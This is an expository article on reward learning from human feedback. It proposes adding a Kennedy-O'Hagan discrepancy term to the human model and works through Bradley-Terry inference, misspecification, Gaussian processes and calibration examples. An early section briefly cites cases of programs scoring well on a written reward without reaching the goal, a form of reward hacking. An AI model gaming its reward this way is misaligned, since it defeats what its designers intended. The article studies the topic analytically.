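# Adding a Kennedy-O'Hagan Discrepancy Term to Reward Learning from Human Feedback

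## How a reward is inferred from human choices

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate what people value from what they choose. These methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each action or outcome, and a second stage of training then produces a system whose behaviour scores highly under that function. Every estimate relies on a human model, an assumed rule for how a person's choices depend on the reward. Human models are simplifications, and their errors can carry over into the estimated reward. Statisticians face a similar problem when they fit imperfect computer models to measurements. Following Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), they add an unknown error function, called the discrepancy term, to the model and estimate it together with the model's parameters. Whether this method would work in reward learning depends on how a reward is inferred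 from human choices.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward beforehand, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is easy to write down for chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A good driver has to balance speed against safety, comfort and much else, and Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example of a task where the exact trade-off is hard to write down.

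Rewards that look sensible can also fail in use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which a program accumulated intermediate points without ever reaching the goal, or left a game early to avoid penalties. In both cases the program scored well on the reward as written, but that reward did not capture what the designer wanted.

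Inverse reinforcement learning takes recorded behaviour from someone who already does a task well and infers a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In a common version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of travel and metres of climb for a cyclist, and the algorithm estimates the weights. It starts from a guess and computes how a person with those weights would ride. It then compares the total minutes and metres of the predicted rides with those of the recorded trips, and adjusts the weights until the totals match. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

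Demonstrations have drawbacks. Somebody has to be able to perform the task well, a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Comparisons require less of people. A labeller sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and the label records only which one was picked. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants help with an email to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred response apologises, explains and promises a new date, while the other suggests "Just say you were busy and didn't have time."

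A reward model is a neural network trained on many such labels to score any response to a request. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) recounts that InstructGPT and HH-RLHF, two influential early projects on training language models from human feedback, both added a scoring layer to a language model and fitted it to human comparisons. Newer systems often score responses against a written rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria. Another language model may do the scoring or comparing, and it serves as a proxy judge when its preference labels replace human ones. The pairwise comparison is still the simplest case that has all the essential parts.

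### From a reward to a choice, and back

People do not pick the best option every time, so a human model has to leave room for inferior choices. The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value(a))

Here value(a) is the reward from action a, including whatever it leads to later, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Dividing each exponential by the sum over all the options gives the probabilities. If three routes are worth 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β = 3, the probability of choosing the best route rises to 0.95. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

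This formula has more than one interpretation. Economists assume that the person always takes the best option, but that part of each option's value is hidden from the observer. If those hidden parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, as Rawat and Rust describe it, uses the same formula to model mistakes. The formula alone therefore can't show whether an odd choice reflects a hidden preference or a mistake.

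With two options and β fixed at 1, the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry rule can also be written in terms of log-odds. The log-odds of preferring A to B are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B, and under Bradley-Terry they equal r(A) − r(B).

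Suppose the polite email has a reward of 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 0.731, so about 73 labellers in 100 should prefer the polite version. Estimation runs the other way. Say that 73 of 100 labellers did prefer it and the difference, d, is unknown. The log-likelihood of d, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed labels, is

73 log σ(d) + 27 log σ(−d)

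The log-likelihood is −69.3 at d = 0 and −66.7 at d = 2. The maximum-likelihood estimate is d = log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, where the log-likelihood peaks at −58.3.

Real data sets rarely ask a hundred people about the same pair. They hold many different requests x, each with a winning response y⁺ and a losing response y⁻, and training adjusts the parameters of one network r to maximise

ℓ(r) = Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

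Each comparison pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, with a strength equal to the probability that the network had assigned to the opposite result. If the network had assigned a probability of 73 per cent to the label, the strength is 0.27. The opposite label would have pushed the scores the other way with a strength of 0.73.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a request changes no prediction. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of a reference option makes the maximiser unique. The scale is also a convention, because doubling β and halving every value in the Boltzmann rule leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

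A Bayesian learner uses the same likelihood but keeps a distribution over reward functions. It starts with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each candidate before any data are seen, multiplies it by the likelihood of the observed choices, and normalizes the product. The posterior that results shows which reward functions fit and how tightly the data constrain them.

### When no setting of the model is right

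This inference assumes that people choose according to the model's rule. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. For example, Bradley-Terry requires that, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log-odds of A over C. If people's choices violate this constraint, no assignment of rewards can match them.

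What does the estimate do then? Write p₀ for the true process and p_θ for the model with parameters θ. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood per observation approaches its expected value under the true process, and that value splits in two:

E[log p_θ(y)] = E[log p₀(y)] − KL(p₀, p_θ)

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, E[log(p₀(y) / p_θ(y))], which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero only when the two agree. The other term on the right does not involve θ, so maximising the likelihood also minimises the divergence. The estimate therefore converges to the best-fitting value, the parameter value at which the wrong model is closest to the true probabilities. White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, in Econometrica (1982), is the classic treatment. In a review of White's later book on the subject, Shalizi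 explains that one settles for convergence to the best approximation to the truth rather than to the truth itself.

Bayesian updating does not correct a misspecified model. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk, in 1966, with the first study of how a posterior behaves under such a model. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved under general conditions that the posterior concentrates near the model distribution with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. This result depends on those conditions. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, describes simulations in which the posterior instead went to a blend of several of the model's distributions, still not the true one, because the blend came closer to the data than any single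 distribution did.

If labellers depart from Bradley-Terry on one pair of responses, fitting the model can spread the error to other pairs. Suppose the true reward differences are 1 between A and B and 1 between B and C, and labellers follow Bradley-Terry on those two pairs, so the better response wins 73.1 per cent of the time. Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 88.1 per cent of the time, but suppose that, for some reason outside the model, A wins only 73.1 per cent. With equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting differences are both 0.685. The fitted model then predicts 66.5 per cent for A against B and for B against C, which is too low, and 79.7 per cent for A against C, which is too high.

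The average divergence from the data is 0.011 at these wrong rewards and 0.028 at the true ones, so the wrong rewards fit better. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the model's standard error for the difference between neighbouring rewards is about 0.18. The true difference of 1 is less than two standard errors from the estimate, so it is still plausible. With 10,000 comparisons of each pair, the standard error is 0.018, the true difference is nearly eighteen standard errors from the estimate, and the log-likelihood is about 495 higher at the wrong rewards than at the true ones. The extra data reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

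The best-fitting value also depends on which questions the labellers received. If nobody had asked them to compare A with C, the same procedure would have recovered 1 and 1.

The reported uncertainty can also mislead. Bochkina explains that when the model is misspecified, the width of the posterior no longer matches the real sampling variation of the estimate. Corrections exist, but a corrected interval describes the uncertainty about the best-fitting value and may still exclude the true one.

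### Noise and systematic error

Some departures from a model don't do this kind of harm. If a labeller's attention wanders now and then, so that some choices err slightly in one direction and others equally in the opposite direction, the errors are random noise and cancel in the long run. The average of n independent measurements, each with a random error of standard deviation 1, has a typical error of 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a hundred measurements and 0.01 for ten thousand. If every measurement is also 0.3 too high, that 0.3 remains in the average however large n becomes. This is a systematic error, and so was the error with A against C, because it recurred in the same direction whenever that pair came up.

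Rewards inferred from choices depend on the assumed distribution of the noise, because that distribution converts the percentage of comparisons a response wins into a difference in reward. Under Bradley-Terry, a response that wins 95.3 per cent of its comparisons has three times the lead in reward of one that wins 73.1 per cent. If the noise is normal, it has about 2.7 times the lead. A human model can therefore get the rewards wrong by assuming the wrong noise distribution, even if nobody is biased in the everyday sense. By contrast, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that when a statistician estimates an unknown curve from numerical measurements, the estimate can converge to the true curve even if the statistician wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed.

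### Gaussian processes

Systematic error often depends on the situation in a way that nobody can write as a formula. Statisticians commonly model a function of unknown form with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Under the standard definition, which Broderick (2026) takes from Rasmussen and Williams, the function's values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions.

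A mean function and a kernel define the Gaussian process. The mean function gives the expected value at each input before any data, and analysts usually set it to zero. The kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. A popular choice, the squared-exponential kernel, makes the correlation between inputs x and x′ equal to exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ is the distance over which the function can change appreciably. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an online textbook, compares the inputs 5 and 10. With a length scale of 10, their correlation is 0.88, and the functions vary slowly and smoothly. With a length scale of 0.1, the correlation is practically zero, so the value at one input gives almost no information about the value at the other.

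Conditioning this prior over functions on observed data gives a posterior over functions. Suppose the function is the temperature's departure from its average through a day, with mean zero, a prior standard deviation of 1 degree and a length scale of two hours. An exact reading at noon is 1 degree above average. The posterior mean for one o'clock is then 0.88 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.47. For five o'clock the mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 1.00, almost the same as in the prior. If the thermometer has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the mean for one o'clock falls to 0.71 and the standard deviation rises to 0.61, because some of the noon reading may be noise.

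The posterior is a central curve with a band around it, narrow near the data and wide far from them. The length scale determines how fast the band widens and how much each reading affects the estimate for the hours around it. An analyst can estimate the length scale from the data or set it from prior knowledge, but where there are no readings nearby, the posterior depends almost entirely on the assumed mean and kernel.

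## What the discrepancy term does for physical models

A computer model of a physical system often has inputs whose values are unknown, such as the rate at which a drug passes from one part of the body to another. Researchers estimate these inputs by comparing the model's output with measurements, which is called calibration. Traditionally, they adjust the inputs until the output fits, then make predictions as though the fitted values were certain. In *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) proposed a method whose predictions account for the remaining uncertainty about the inputs. The predictions also correct for faults in the model itself, which leave a gap between the measurements and even the best-fitting output. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave this correction, the discrepancy term, a Gaussian process prior.

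### The Kennedy-O'Hagan equation

The method treats each observation as the sum of three parts:

z_i = ρ · η(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + e_i

One of the original test cases was a 1993 radiation release at Tomsk-7, a chemical plant in Russia, described in *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (Vaidyanathan, 2014). The data are 695 measurements of radioactive ruthenium on the ground. In the equation, z_i is the i-th measurement and x_i is its location relative to the plant and the wind. The function η is the computer model, here a formula for how a plume drifts and settles. Its unknown inputs θ, the amount of material released and the speed at which it settles, are the same at every location. The last term, e_i, is random measurement error, which is independent between locations and normal with mean zero and variance σ².

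The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between the real deposition at x and the model's output at the true value of θ. If the plume formula ignored a hill, for example, it might predict too little deposition on the near slope and too much behind it. The Gaussian process prior makes δ similar at neighbouring locations, which distinguishes it from the noise. If the computer model is slow, a second Gaussian process, fitted to a limited number of runs, replaces η.

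The constant ρ rescales the model's whole output. Many later accounts leave it out, which amounts to setting ρ = 1. A free ρ can duplicate the effect of a model parameter. If η is θx, the data depend on ρ and θ only through their product, so no number of measurements can separate them.

Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, calls this framework perhaps the most widely cited explicit treatment of model error. An explicit treatment adds a term for the error, while an implicit one leaves the model unchanged and widens the uncertainty around it, for instance by assuming noisier measurements.

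### Estimating the parameters and the discrepancy together

Write z, η(θ) and δ for the lists of measurements, model outputs and discrepancies at the observed inputs, and K for the matrix of prior covariances between those discrepancies. With ρ = 1 and with the kernel and noise variance fixed, the logarithm of the joint posterior is, up to a constant,

log p(θ, δ | z) = −‖z − η(θ) − δ‖² / (2σ²) − ½ δᵀK⁻¹δ + log p(θ)

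The first term penalises combinations of θ and δ that miss the measurements. The second penalises a discrepancy that is large, or that varies faster than the kernel makes likely. The third is the prior on θ. A poor value of θ can still fit the measurements if δ makes up the difference, but the second term then penalises the larger or rougher δ that this requires.

Often the analyst wants only θ and integrates δ out, which means averaging over all the functions that δ might be. Since δ and the noise are independent and both normal, their sum is normal too, and the likelihood becomes

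z ~ N(η(θ), K + σ²I)

where I is the identity matrix. Without a discrepancy term the covariance would be σ²I alone. Adding K changes how strongly a given set of misses counts against θ. Take two observations one length scale apart, so that the squared-exponential kernel gives their discrepancies a correlation of 0.61. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ a prior standard deviation of 0.3. If the model falls short by 0.2 at both inputs, the noise-only likelihood puts the log-likelihood 4 below that of a perfect fit. With δ in the model, the drop is only 0.26. If the model misses by 0.2 in opposite directions, the noise-only drop is again 4, but the drop with δ is 0.88, because a smooth discrepancy explains two misses of the same sign more easily than two of opposite sign.

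The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* describes how to compute the posterior. A program proposes a value of θ, runs the computer model at the observed inputs, and subtracts the outputs from the measurements. It evaluates the normal density of these residuals under the covariance K + σ²I, multiplies by the prior, and compares the result with that of the current θ. It then accepts or rejects the proposal at random, and is more likely to accept values with higher posterior density. After many rounds, the accepted values form a sample from the posterior. For each sampled θ, conditioning on the residuals also gives a posterior for δ, just as conditioning on a few thermometer readings gives a temperature curve for the whole day.

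According to Vaidyanathan, Kennedy and O'Hagan estimated the unknown kernels and noise variance in two stages. They first fitted the kernel of the stand-in for η to the computer runs, then estimated ρ, the noise variance and the kernel of δ from the measurements. They held all these values fixed while computing the posterior for θ.

### Physical parameters and tuning parameters

What counts as a successful calibration depends on whether θ is a physical parameter or a tuning parameter, a distinction that *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) follows. A physical parameter, such as the acceleration due to gravity, has a meaning in the science behind the model, so it has a true value that does not depend on the model. A tuning parameter, such as the grid spacing a program uses to solve its equations, has no such meaning, and its "true" value is whatever makes the model fit best.

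Li and Xiong give an example in which the two aims conflict. Somebody throws a ball downwards at 1 metre per second from a height of 8 metres, and a model that ignores air resistance predicts its height. Gravity in their simulation is 10 metres per second squared, but the model best matches the ball's actual path over the first second when gravity is set to 7.41. After one second the ball is at a height of 3.52 metres. The model predicts 3.30 metres with gravity set to 7.41 and 2.00 metres with the true value. The 7.41 setting is therefore better for predicting where such a ball will be, but it is a wrong estimate of gravity.

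Real models show the same effect. Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023) report in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* that global climate models need a much larger ocean viscosity than is physically realistic. This is well understood to happen because the programs solve the equations only approximately, at separate points. The viscosity parameter in the program is therefore a different quantity from the viscosity of sea water, and its fitted value is not a measurement of the sea.

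The goal for a tuning parameter is, by definition, the best-fitting value, and the parameter can absorb the model's errors without harm as long as the model stays within the conditions of the fit. A discrepancy term can still improve the predictions, but whether it also protects θ from the model's errors matters only for physical parameters.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, tested that hope on a model small enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort x into work. In theory the work is βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and the true efficiency is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and similar effects, and it produces

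ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At x = 1 the loss is small, since the machine produces 0.62 units of work where the theory predicts 0.65. At x = 4 it produces 2.17 where the theory predicts 2.60. The efficiency still has a clear physical meaning as the slope of the real curve at x = 0, where the losses vanish.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) fits the straight line βx to noisy observations without a discrepancy term. The table gives the estimate of β, with its posterior standard deviation in brackets, for observations spread evenly over different ranges of effort.

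| Range of x | 11 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

With 91 observations between 0.1 and 4, the estimate is more than six standard deviations from the true efficiency. More data would shrink the standard deviation further and bring the estimate to the best-fitting value, 0.565. That value depends on the range of inputs because a least-squares line averages the ratio of work to effort over the observed inputs, weighting each by x². The ratio falls from 0.647 at x = 0.1 to 0.542 at x = 4, so observations at high effort lower the estimate.

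The same thing happens in O'Hagan's second example, where an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium does. The object's real temperature peaks at 12.2, at time 2.2. O'Hagan fitted a two-parameter model to 91 observations up to time 1, and it predicted a peak of 19.4 at time 5.0. The posterior standard deviations were 1.55 for the peak and 0.47 for its time, so both estimates were more than four standard deviations too high.

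Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added δ(x) to the straight line and gave it a plain zero-mean Gaussian process prior. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as data accumulated, but it still missed the true value of 0.65.

A calculation with two observations shows how this can happen. Suppose the machine produces 1.18 units of work at x = 2 and 2.17 at x = 4, which are the values on the real curve, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the prior on β is flat. Without δ, the estimate of β is 0.552 with a standard deviation of 0.022, so the true value is more than four standard deviations away. Adding a δ with a prior standard deviation of 0.3 and a length scale of 2 raises the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.079. The true value is now within 1.4 standard deviations, but the estimate has moved slightly further from it, to 0.540.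 The posterior mean of δ is 0.09 at x = 2 and 0.01 at x = 4, whereas the real losses are −0.12 and −0.43. A low efficiency with almost no discrepancy fits the data about as well as the true efficiency with a large negative discrepancy, and the zero-mean prior makes small discrepancies more probable. The line and δ together still give 1.17 and 2.17, which nearly match the observations.

Assuming noisier measurements would have helped less than adding the discrepancy term. Independent errors with the same total variance would have a standard deviation of about 0.32. With 91 observations between 0.1 and 4, the posterior standard deviation of β would then shrink to 0.014, and the posterior would again exclude the true value. A correlated error keeps the posterior wide because nearby observations share the same error, so adding more of them doesn't average it away.

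Prediction went better than estimation within the range of the data. At x = 1.5, the model with δ predicted the machine's work accurately and improved with more observations. At x = 6, outside the observed range, more data did not help. The wide prediction interval was still adequate, but O'Hagan notes that predictions get worse as x increases. Far from the data, δ returns to its prior mean of zero, so the prediction comes from the straight line alone. At x = 20, a line with an efficiency of 0.57 predicts 11.4 units of work, but the machine produces 6.5.

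Knowing the true efficiency would not fix this extrapolation, because a line with a slope of 0.65 predicts 13. Even at x = 6, where the machine produces 3.0, the biased slope of 0.571 gives a closer prediction (3.4) than the true slope does (3.9). The true parameter improves a prediction outside the data only if the analyst also knows how the discrepancy behaves there.

The estimate of β improved when Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan included what an engineer would know about friction. They required δ to have zero value and zero slope at x = 0, and a negative slope at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. The slope of the real curve at zero is β plus the slope of δ, so when δ is flat there, β equals the real curve's slope, which observations at low effort can reveal. If δ is negative at some input, β must exceed the ratio of work to effort at that input. At x = 0.5 this means an efficiency above 0.634, which rules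 out the best-fitting value of 0.565. The study concludes that an analyst can expect to recover true physical values only with realistic prior information about the discrepancy.

With a plain Gaussian process as the discrepancy term, the posterior sometimes covers the true value. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) reports a simulation with a model of blood flow. Without a discrepancy term, the posteriors for the physical parameters were biased and overconfident. Adding one widened the posterior for the resistance of the vessels enough to include the true value. The wider posterior reflects the uncertainty better, but it gives little guidance on where in its range the true value lies.

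### Predicting well with the wrong parameters

The accurate prediction at x = 1.5 was an instance of a general result. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, proved that predictions of the physical response can converge to the truth even when calibration does not recover θ. For any value of θ, even a wrong one, the difference between reality and the computer model is a function of x. If that function is smooth and the observations are dense enough, a Gaussian process can learn it, and adding it to the computer model's output then gives the correct prediction.

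When the measurements have no noise, the bound on the prediction error is proportional to h^v, where h is the greatest distance from any input in the region to the nearest observed input, and v is the smoothness of the kernel. With v = 2, halving h cuts the bound to a quarter. The same bound holds for every θ in the permitted range, so it does not depend on having found the right one.

With noisy measurements at randomly chosen inputs, the error shrinks more slowly. For a single input variable and v = 2.5, it falls in proportion to n^(−0.43), so halving it takes about five times as many observations. The predicted variance also converges to the variance of the measurement noise, so the stated uncertainty of a new measurement becomes correct. Calibration does not improve these rates, though it can lower the error by a constant factor. But the estimate of θ can depend on the assumed kernel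 no matter how much data there is.

These theorems apply to the sum of the computer model and the discrepancy, inside the region that the observations fill. They guarantee nothing about either part alone. Wilkinson and Lanyon give a similar rule of thumb, that a discrepancy term can correct a model's predictions but correcting the inferences about its parameters is much harder.

*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) still says that a discrepancy term helps prevent biased parameter estimates, because it avoids attributing structural errors to the parameters. It recommends the term when the residuals after calibration form a smooth or correlated pattern, and it calls careful priors essential. Judging by the simple machine, the parameter's protection comes mostly from the priors.

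### The proposal for reward learning

Reward learning has the same parts as calibration. The human model corresponds to the computer model, the reward to the unknown parameter θ, and the recorded choices to the measurements. The proposal is to add a discrepancy term to the human model, estimate it together with the reward, and train a system on the reward alone. The argument for this depends on four premises.

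1. **The reward absorbs errors of the human model.** When people's choices depart systematically from the assumed rule, fitting the rule shifts the estimated reward, as friction shifted the estimated efficiency from 0.65 to 0.565.
2. **A discrepancy term gives those errors another place to go.** Some function δ, added to the human model, reproduces the departures while the reward keeps its true value.
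3. **The fit sends them there.** Many combinations of reward and δ may match the choices about equally well, and estimation has to select one in which δ contains the errors and the reward contains what people value.
4. **The reward that remains is the right thing to optimise.** A system trained on it does better by people's values than a system trained on the reward from the uncorrected model.

In the simple machine, friction did bias the estimate of efficiency, and a Gaussian process was flexible enough to represent the losses. The plain version failed at the step corresponding to premise 3, and only knowledge about friction from outside the measurements improved the result.

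Premise 4 treats the reward as a physical parameter, with a true value apart from how well it predicts choices. If the reward were only a tuning parameter, there would be no reason to prefer the corrected value to the best-fitting one. The premise also involves extrapolation, because a system that optimises a reward searches for responses that score higher than those the labellers compared. When the machine model was used to predict output at high effort, the true efficiency without the discrepancy term predicted worse than the biased efficiency. Reward learning differs if the discrepancy consists of people's mistakes, because a designer would want to leave those out of the system's goal. But if δ has absorbed part of what people value, removing it makes the goal worse.

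## How errors in the human model end up in the reward

Premise 1 of the proposal is that the reward absorbs errors in the human model. Steinhardt and Evans described some simple cases in a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning. In one, someone who wants a drink goes to a cafe, not knowing that it has already closed. An algorithm that assumes people know all the relevant facts may infer that the person wanted a walk instead.

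In a longer example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and finishes it on the last day. The work takes 1 unit of effort, and the algorithm estimates R, the value she places on finishing. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, so every idle day is evidence that R is below 1. Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with a model that allowed for random mistakes but not for procrastination. After six idle days, the inferred probability that Alice didn't care about the task was very high. When she finished on the ninth day, the estimate only went back to roughly its starting value, because the model treated the whole sequence as random noise.

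A second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a benefit or cost d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full size. Under this model, the probability that Alice didn't care never became high. To see why, suppose that k = 1, that R is 2.5, and that the reward arrives the day after she works. Working today is worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25 to her, but working tomorrow seems to be worth 2.5/3 − 1/2 = 0.33, so she waits. The comparison is the same every day until the last, when she works because the only alternative is to get nothing. She values the task at two and a half times its cost, but the first model estimates its value to be less than its cost.

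A wrong reward can also predict behaviour almost perfectly. If somebody does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that they enjoy boring work predicts 99 per cent of their actions. A model that includes the real goal but has small errors about how the work leads to it may predict fewer.

### How far a small error can move the reward

The human models in these examples left out something large. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the human model can cause more than a small error in the reward. They measured error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the estimated reward parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*.

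Their first theorem on this is discouraging. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose choice probabilities are as close to the model's as one likes, in every situation and for every reward. Each recorded action is also the one this person was most likely to take. The theorem nevertheless puts the squared error above half of the largest squared distance between any two permitted parameter values. (The construction strictly guarantees only a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of a range is never more than half the range away from the truth.)

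In the illustration, actions are numbers from 0 to 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. The only recorded action is 1, so the algorithm infers that θ is close to 1. The person's real θ is close to 0, but people with such a θ choose actions in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times more often than the model assumes. The interval is so narrow that this hardly changes the overall distribution, and a second action sampled from this person would almost never land in it. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every data set, but it gives little reason to expect such errors from ordinary data.

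The second result is a bound on the expected error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π*, π̃)]

Here π* is the person's choice probabilities and π̃ is the model's, both at the true reward, and the average on the right is over the situations the person meets. The constant c comes from the assumption of strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)θ².

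With unlimited data, the model's average log-likelihood at θ* is below that of the true process by exactly the divergence. No parameter value can give a higher average log-likelihood than the true process, so moving from θ* to the best-fitting value θ̃ gains at most the divergence. By the curvature assumption, if θ* is at distance d from the peak at θ̃, it is at least (c/2)d² below it, so (c/2)d² cannot exceed the divergence. Hong and colleagues also state the bound for finite samples, but their proof mistakenly treats an average over the person's real actions as a divergence evaluated at θ̃, so the unlimited-data version is safer to rely on.

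If the reward difference in a single Bradley-Terry comparison is known to be between −3 and 3, c is 0.045. Suppose the true difference is 1. The model then predicts that labellers choose the better response 73.1 per cent of the time, but they actually choose it 80 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.013, so the error in the reward difference is at most 0.75 under the bound. The actual error is log(0.8/0.2) − 1 = 0.39. Because the bound applies to the squared error, dividing the divergence by 100 divides the maximum error by only 10.

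Strong log-concavity excludes cases where an action becomes less attractive as θ increases and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found such a case in a grid of only nine cells, where going up from the centre is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the person go up can't tell whether θ is low or high. The likelihood has two peaks, and a small error in the human model can determine which is higher. The assumption also fails for a neural reward model if θ is the network's weights. Swapping two hidden units leaves every output unchanged, so the likelihood can't have the single peak the assumption implies.

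### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence for two biases: false beliefs about what actions lead to, and a wrong discount factor γ, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but their constants are so large that the experiments are more informative. For false beliefs, the constant is 75,000 with five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, which are the values in their own test grids.

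The first experiments used three 8-by-4 grids with walls, lava, a goal worth 3 and a waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. The algorithm had to estimate only the goal's reward, on a scale from 1 to 4. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves went astray and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was closer and safer. Others were too impatient and settled for the waypoint. An algorithm that assumes these people are patient can explain their choice only by lowering its estimate of the goal's reward. In all three grids, the reward error grew with the divergence and stayed small where the divergence was small.

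Lunar Lander is a video game in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad. Here the unknown was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had not finished learning the game. Hong and colleagues drew ten data sets of 10,000 observations each and found the same pattern.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a simplified version and trained a program to imitate their pooled flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The assumed model was a blend of a near-optimal pilot and the imitation. The more the blend resembled the imitation, the smaller the reward error.

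These results support premise 1 and suggest that the damage is often proportional to the model's error. But a blend moves straight towards the right answer, which real improvements to a human model may not do. Each experiment also estimated only one number, so an error could only push the reward up or down.

### Which models tolerate which errors

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward functions of any form. Write g for the rule by which a person really turns a reward into behaviour, and f for the rule that the algorithm assumes. A person with reward R* behaves as g(R*), and with unlimited data the algorithm finds some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

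1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the fitted reward is as good as the true one.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards are equivalent, so the model would work if it were right.
3. The model f can produce every behaviour that g can produce.
4. The two rules differ.

The third condition means that the wrong model fits the behaviour exactly. Skalse and Abate thus call a model misspecified whenever it differs from the real rule, even if some reward reproduces the data perfectly. An analyst could have noticed the friction in the simple machine because it bent the measurements away from every straight line, but the errors that Skalse and Abate study don't show up as a poor fit to the data.

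Under the weaker of two standards, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same best policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The table compares three common human models. The maximum-causal-entropy model assumes that people maximise their reward plus a weighted bonus for keeping their choices random.

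| Assumed model | The best policies come out right if | The whole ranking comes out right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | the model is exactly right | no guarantee, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | the person acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same best policies | only the weight on randomness is wrong |

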